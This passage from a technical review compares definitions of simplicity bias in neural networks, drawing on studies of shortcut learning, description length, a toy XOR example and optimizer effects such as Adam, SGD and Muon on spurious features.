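In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had already used prequential code lengths to predict shortcuts in text. Their models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is correct, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The core feature is whether the negation is in the right place to permit "ever". The spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negation word at all, as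 both of these do.

Lovering and colleagues used probing to measure how easily a classifier could extract each feature from a pretrained model. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on about 2,000 sentences in which the two features mostly occurred together. The exceptions were counterexamples, which had the spurious feature but not the core one. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% to find how many a model needed before it classified almost every test sentence correctly.

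Models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature had a short description relative to the spurious one. Across 20 datasets, the rank correlation between the ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the core feature's and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature had the shorter description, models could learn to use it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that description length causes the preference. To test that, they suggest extra training that shortens a feature's description before the main task.

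In one experiment with sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, its description length was about 290 bits, and the network succeeded with one counterexample per thousand sequences. When the core feature was instead that the first and last numbers matched, the network failed even with many counterexamples. The description length was then about 398,000 bits, roughly twice what it would take to send all 200,000 labels without a model. The early networks had overfitted and made confident mistakes, so very high description lengths partly measure how badly a network does on little data.

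*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when GPT-2 was fine-tuned with rewards instead of labels. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone, depending on a core feature of the prompt. When training included no counterexamples, the model earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. The study left out runs where the model did not learn a good policy, which limits how far the result applies.

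In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) used standard reading tests instead of artificial sentences. They studied three shortcuts for finding an answer in a passage: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and looking for the right type of name. They trained models on questions that all three shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions that only one could answer. The models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, and they seemed to have learned a mixture of shortcuts.

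Shinoda and colleagues measured description length on training questions for which only one of the three shortcuts worked. On the NaturalQuestions dataset, BERT needed 6,280 bits when that shortcut was to look in the first sentence and about 12,000 for either of the others. Models usually preferred the shortcuts with shorter descriptions. On the SQuAD dataset, however, RoBERTa preferred the first sentence, even though that shortcut needed 4,220 bits and matching words needed only 3,730.

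Their results on counterexamples seem to conflict with those of Lovering and colleagues, but the two studies used different goals. Lovering and colleagues looked for near-perfect scores, while this study looked for equal scores on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. Shortcuts with shorter descriptions needed a smaller share of counterexamples to reach equal scores. The share was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut and 90% for one of the shortcuts with longer descriptions in multiple-choice tests. Equal scores do not necessarily mean that a model has stopped using the shortcut, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

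### The charge of circularity

If "simple" means "quickly learned by this network", the claim that networks prefer simple features is nearly circular. The same feature may also have a different description length under a different network. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data must also include the learning algorithm. The algorithm's description has the same length for every feature, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, but the algorithm's built-in preferences still affect each feature's description length.

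Describing a model by its weights still requires choosing a code for them. Shaw and colleagues note that one can choose almost any code, and that this choice determines which models count as short. Sterkenburg and colleagues treat the choice of description language as part of the bias, so anyone who attributes good generalisation to simplicity has to explain why simplicity in that language should help.

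The best reply to the charge of circularity is that researchers measured the description length of each feature separately, then used those lengths to predict what happens when the features compete. The digit measurement came from a network trained only on digits, with no colour to compete with them. Its learning curve could easily have failed to predict which feature a network would favour when both were present, since features can interfere with one another, as in gradient starvation, or help one another, as in Ricci and colleagues' experiments with wave amplitudes. Such a prediction did fail for RoBERTa's preference on SQuAD. Marty and colleagues also predicted how much data it would take for the preference to change, which would not be possible if the claim were circular.

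Marty and colleagues allow the ideal compressor to choose partly trained models. If a network that has learned one feature has the same loss on the shuffled images as on the original ones, the model that gives the shortest total description for that feature at $N$ examples is the one trained on all $N$. The length of that description is the whole area under the network's learning curve. The theory then predicts that a network will switch to the digit once a digit-only network has built up less total loss than a colour-only network. Comparing only their losses at $N$ would predict an earlier switch, but Marty and colleagues did not test their theory against this simpler rule.

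The reply also doesn't explain why the digit needs a longer description than the colour. Prequential coding only measures the difference. An explanation would have to come from properties of the images and the network, such as the variance of the colour or the number of pixels it covers.

### Isolating a feature in a photograph

Measuring a feature's description length requires shuffling everything else, so the method has the same limits as the shuffling tests. It works on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, but in an ordinary photograph someone would first have to separate the features, such as a gull and the sea behind it.

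Selecting examples, as Shinoda and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. It can separate one shortcut from another, but the core feature gives the right label in every example, so no selection of correctly labelled photographs can make the background predict the label when the bird doesn't. Shinoda and colleagues could therefore compare the description lengths of shortcuts only with each other, not with that of real reading comprehension.

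The theory also assumes that each model uses separate features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often only partly predictive and may interact. A network might use the sea for most photographs and the shape of the bill for doubtful ones. The two features might also share edge detectors, so a description of both would be shorter than their separate descriptions combined. To include such combinations as candidates, the theory would need a separate description length for each one.

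Measuring these description lengths takes a lot of computation, because every point on a learning curve requires training a new network until it stops improving. Marty and colleagues therefore used a small fully connected network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Training every network until it stops improving also hides the effect of limited training time, which the formula omits. In *Sometimes less is more*, a transformer with a fixed number of training steps learned 18-bit parities worse from 80,000 examples than from 8,000. A theory in which more data always favours complex features would not have predicted that result.

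## Where the definitions agree and disagree

The nine definitions are hard to compare directly because they describe different kinds of things. For example, description length applies to a model of one feature, while low-order statistics are properties of the data.

| Definition | What counts as simple | Proposed cause of the preference | Must someone name the features first? | Most natural data tested |
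|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces | A feature | Every example pushes the weight on a linear feature the same way | Yes | MNIST-CIFAR |
| Strength | A feature (a kernel direction) | Confident examples stop supplying gradient | No | CelebA |
| Boolean complexity | A function of bits | Bits that correlate with the label get larger early gradients | Yes | Waterbirds |
| Few input directions | A trained network | One separable coordinate gives the largest margin | No | Imagenette |
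| Availability | A feature | Large or directly readable features have more effect on the output | Usually | ImageNet |
| Random weights | A function | Simple functions fill most of weight space | No | CIFAR-10 |
| Low-order statistics | The data | Low-order terms dominate the gradient early on | No | ImageNet, Wikipedia text |
| Variance | A feature | A penalty on weights shrinks high-variance directions least | Yes | Waterbirds, MultiNLI |
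| Description length | A model of one feature | Training acts like compression of the labels | Yes | Reading tests such as SQuAD |

Some of the evidence in the last column is weaker than it looks. The Imagenette test of the "few input directions" definition used features from a pretrained network. The CelebA result shows that a remedy works, but it does not show that strength predicts which feature a network will use.

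The definitions of simplicity based on random weights and on description length are more closely related than they look. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a code that a sender and receiver can use if they share a network architecture, and it gives shorter descriptions to functions that fill a larger share of weight space.

### A strong linear cue against a faint non-linear one

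Suppose each bird photograph comes down to three numbers. One is the whiteness of the bird, which is $a$ for waterbirds and $-a$ for landbirds. The other two are the brightness of the upper and lower halves of the background, each $b$ or $-b$. In waterbird photographs the halves match, because the sea reflects the sky, and in landbird photographs they differ. If $y$ is the label (1 or −1) and $s$ is a random sign, the input is

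$$x=(ay,\;bs,\;bsy).$$

Whiteness is a linear cue, while the background is an XOR cue, or two-bit parity. The product of the background's two brightness values is always $b^2y$, which gives the label, but neither value alone helps predict it.

With $a=3$ and $b=1$, every definition that gives a ranking ranks whiteness as simpler than the background. Whiteness needs one cut, while the background's two halves need two lines. It is a parity of one bit instead of two, it has more amplification, and a network can extract it without a non-linear step. It shows up in the class averages, whereas the background shows up only in the covariances. Its variance is nine times that of either half, and unlike either half, it correlates linearly with the label. The theorem by Morwani and colleagues gives the same ranking if a symmetric slab replaces the two halves.

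In the kernel regime we can calculate how strong the preference is. The kernel that Morwani and colleagues use for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is

$$K(x,x')=\frac{\lVert x\rVert\lVert x'\rVert}{\pi}\Big[2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big],$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. After training on these photographs, the output for any combination of signs is proportional to

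$$\lambda_{\text{bird}}\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)+\lambda_{\text{back}}\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2x_3),$$

so the cue with the larger eigenvalue decides the label when bird and background disagree. Writing $r=a^2/(a^2+2b^2)$ and $g(u)=\frac1\pi\big[2u\arcsin u+\sqrt{1-u^2}\big]$, and leaving out a common factor, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_{\text{bird}}=r,\qquad \lambda_{\text{back}}=\tfrac14\big[1+g(1-2r)-2g(r)\big].$$

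For $a=3$ and $b=1$, the bird's eigenvalue is about 20 times larger.

### A faint linear cue against a high-variance XOR

Now let $a=1$ and $b=3$, so the bird is only slightly whiter or darker than average and the background varies strongly. *Sometimes less is more* predicts that the measures of simplicity will agree except on carefully constructed functions, such as this one.

The bird is still the simpler feature when measured by straight pieces or Boolean complexity, because neither depends on the size of the numbers. Experiments by Shah and colleagues give this some support. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they saw the preference for a linear coordinate persist even when it had a smaller margin than a 3-slab coordinate. But the number of pieces depends on how the feature is defined. If the feature is the product of the two brightness values, one cut is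 enough for the background too.

The definition based on low-order statistics also ranks the bird first, since averages come before covariances. But it has no rule for how large a covariance must be to outweigh a small difference in averages.

In the covariance account, the background has no effect. Bombari and Mondelli prove that reliance on a spurious feature cannot exceed the largest singular value of its covariance matrix with the core feature, and here every entry of that matrix is zero, however large $b$ is. Their random-features model does not change this, because their proof assumes an odd activation function, for which reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the output. Reversing the brightness of both halves does not change whether they match, so an odd function cannot track whether they do.

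It is unclear whether the background is the more available feature. It is more amplified, but a network needs a non-linear step to extract it, much as it does for a nested feature. Hermann and colleagues varied amplification and nesting in separate experiments, and their formula for the bias covers only amplification and predictivity, so it can't be used to weigh amplification against nesting.

Strength does not separate the bird from the background. The two always agree in training, so the decomposition of the kernel gives one direction that contains both. Morwani and colleagues' theorem does not apply either, because the linear cue is too faint and the two halves are not independent given the label. Their definition would fit both a network that used one direction for the bird and a network that used two for the background, provided the input had many other directions.

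In the kernel calculation, the background's eigenvalue is now about five times the bird's, and the ranking reverses when $b$ is about $1.4a$. A network with very small starting weights switches a little earlier, when $b$ is about $1.22a$. Its hidden units turn towards the directions where Tsoy and Konstantinov's function $G$ has the largest magnitude, which is $a/4$ along the whiteness axis and $\sqrt{a^2+2b^2}/8$ in the direction of any one of the four kinds of photograph. Below this value of $b$, the fastest-growing units use only the bird. Above it, each unit matches one kind of photograph, and the background decides mismatched cases if the four groups are equally strong.

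Linear regression never switches. The result also depends on the number of other inputs. If each photograph also contains $D$ noise values of variance 1, the early push towards the background in the kernel network falls to roughly $b^4/D$, while the push towards the bird stays at $a^2$. With $a=1$ and 10,000 noise values, $b$ would have to be about 10 for the two pushes to be equal. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, the number of inputs grows while the variances stay bounded, so the XOR cue would fade even without the assumption about the activation function.

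The random-weights definition gives different answers depending on whether one uses Lempel-Ziv complexity or the Gaussian process. Lempel-Ziv complexity ignores the size of the inputs. If whiteness is the first of the three bits, its complexity is 9 and the XOR's is 12. The Gaussian process depends on the size of the inputs, and favours the background much as the trained kernel does.

Description length depends on the learner, as Marty and colleagues note. A linear classifier using the background would still need about one bit per label, however many photographs it was trained on. A network given the product of the two brightness values as an input could learn the background as easily as a linear cue.

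### Which part of training creates the preference

The toy example changes the learner but not the training data. Experiments with optimisers do the same on images and text, keeping the network fixed and changing only the training method.

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on four standard datasets. The only one not described so far is CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups serve as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs, with the spread for the worst group.

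| Dataset | Average, SGD | Average, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7 | 86.3 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

On the two image datasets, the difference between Adam and SGD is smaller than the spread between runs. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried several settings for Adam on these datasets but took SGD's settings from earlier work. The gaps on text are large, but on CivilComments Adam was also almost 11 points better on average, so SGD may simply have trained badly. The 13-point gap on MultiNLI is better evidence, because the averages differ by less than 2 points.

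Their results on MNIST-CIFAR suggest another reason why Shah and colleagues saw no benefit from Adam. When the digit matched the label in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18 was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When it matched in 99%, both accuracies were close to zero. In Shah and colleagues' data the digit always matched, so Adam may help only when enough training images have a digit that doesn't match the label.

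Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied a newer optimiser that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon changes the update for each weight matrix. If the gradient, with momentum, has the singular value decomposition $USV^{\top}$, Muon aims for the step

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

Leaving out $S$ means that the weights move as far along a weak direction as along a strong one.

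For a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns a direction of strength $s$ in a time proportional to $1/s$, while a simplified version of Muon takes a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. For directions of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one. The simplified Muon grows the weights for both directions at the same rate, so it learns the weaker one in half the time because those weights don't have to grow as much.

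To test this on images, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position depended on the digit, so both the digit and the pixel gave the label. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on digits without the pixel, and on digits with the pixel for a different label. On the mismatched images, the SGD network ended up predicting the digit's label more often, and the Muon network predicted the pixel's label more often. A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimiser changed only how much the network relied on each feature.

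Which optimiser did better depended on the brightness of the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on digits alone. As the pixel got brighter, networks trained with SGD relied on it more, and Muon did better. This pattern also held when only 95% or 90% of training images had the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD in the basic version of this test, which contradicts a general claim that Adam is more robust to shortcuts. Vasudeva and colleagues, who found Adam better on MNIST, used a coloured patch of four pixels as the shortcut. A stronger shortcut might explain the difference.

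The faint pixel is close to a natural version of the faint linear cue. A single straight cut is enough to detect it, but networks trained with SGD relied on the digit instead. This is evidence against ranking features' simplicity by the number of straight pieces in their decision boundaries. The comparison is imperfect because a linear classifier can read most handwritten digits. The reported accuracies are also the best reached at any point in training, and knowing when to stop to get them would require test images without the shortcut.

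Learning features evenly can also stop a network from learning a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, which were not in the training data, but the one trained with Muon could not. SGD's advantage disappeared when they used cross-entropy or added layer normalisation or fully connected layers. None of these experiments tested large models.

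These results show that the architecture and data alone do not fix the preference. The optimiser is not its only source either, since activation functions, cross-entropy and dataset size also change which features networks use. The starting weights may matter less than the random-weights definition suggests. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats simplicity as something that develops during training and argues that the random, finite steps of SGD can erase part of what the starting weights determined.

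### Whether a feature can be simple on its own

Some measures of simplicity, such as the number of straight pieces and the degree of a Boolean function, can be defined for a feature without reference to a network. But both depend on which numbers count as inputs, and the XOR example shows that they do not always predict what a network will use. Linear regression cannot detect the background in that example. For a kernel network, the background is secondary when $b$ is below $1.4a$ and dominant above that, but adding noise inputs makes it secondary again.

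When simplicity is used to predict what a network will use, it depends on the learner and the dataset as well as the feature. "The sea is simpler than the gull" is a claim about certain networks trained on certain photographs. Such a claim can still be useful, because when a cue is linear, strong and present in the class averages, most learners are likely to favour it and the definitions give the same ranking. Disagreements between the definitions matter when a cue has some of these properties but not others, as with a large pattern that is hard to decode or a tiny metal token on an X-ray.

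### Three kinds of failure on natural data

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says that earlier measures based on input projections, straight boundaries or accuracy gaps all rely on carefully controlled datasets, but Morwani and colleagues also measured projections on the ordinary photographs of Imagenette. The definitions fail on photographs and text for different reasons, and most avoid at least one of the following problems.

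Some features, such as "gull", do not correspond to any single input coordinate. This is a problem for definitions based on straight pieces, Boolean complexity, amplification, variance and description length, because someone must separate the features before these definitions can be applied. Definitions based on strength, few input directions, random weights and low-order statistics avoid the problem. V-information avoids part of it, because a search finds the features.

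Some of the theories cover only models that learn no features. Strength assumes a fixed kernel, and the variance account covers linear regression and random features. The kernel theory of availability and the Gaussian process used for photographs have the same limit. Shah and colleagues' proof, Morwani and colleagues' main theorem and the parity theory of Qiu and colleagues let the hidden weights change, but only in networks with one hidden layer. Researchers measured description length and low-order statistics on networks trained in the ordinary way, so these measures are not limited to models that learn no features.

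The definitions differ in whether they need a trained network. The number of input directions a network uses, the number of pieces in its decision boundary, and V-information all describe what it has already learned. A feature's strength, its variance, its readability in an untrained network, the functions that random weights produce, and low-order statistics are all available before training. Description length falls in between because it requires training, but only on one feature at a time.

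Only the definition based on low-order statistics avoids all three problems, because it doesn't refer to features. For the same reason, it can't be used to rank the sea and the gull by simplicity. Definitions based on straight pieces, variance or description length can be used to compare the two, but only after someone has separated the sea from the gull.
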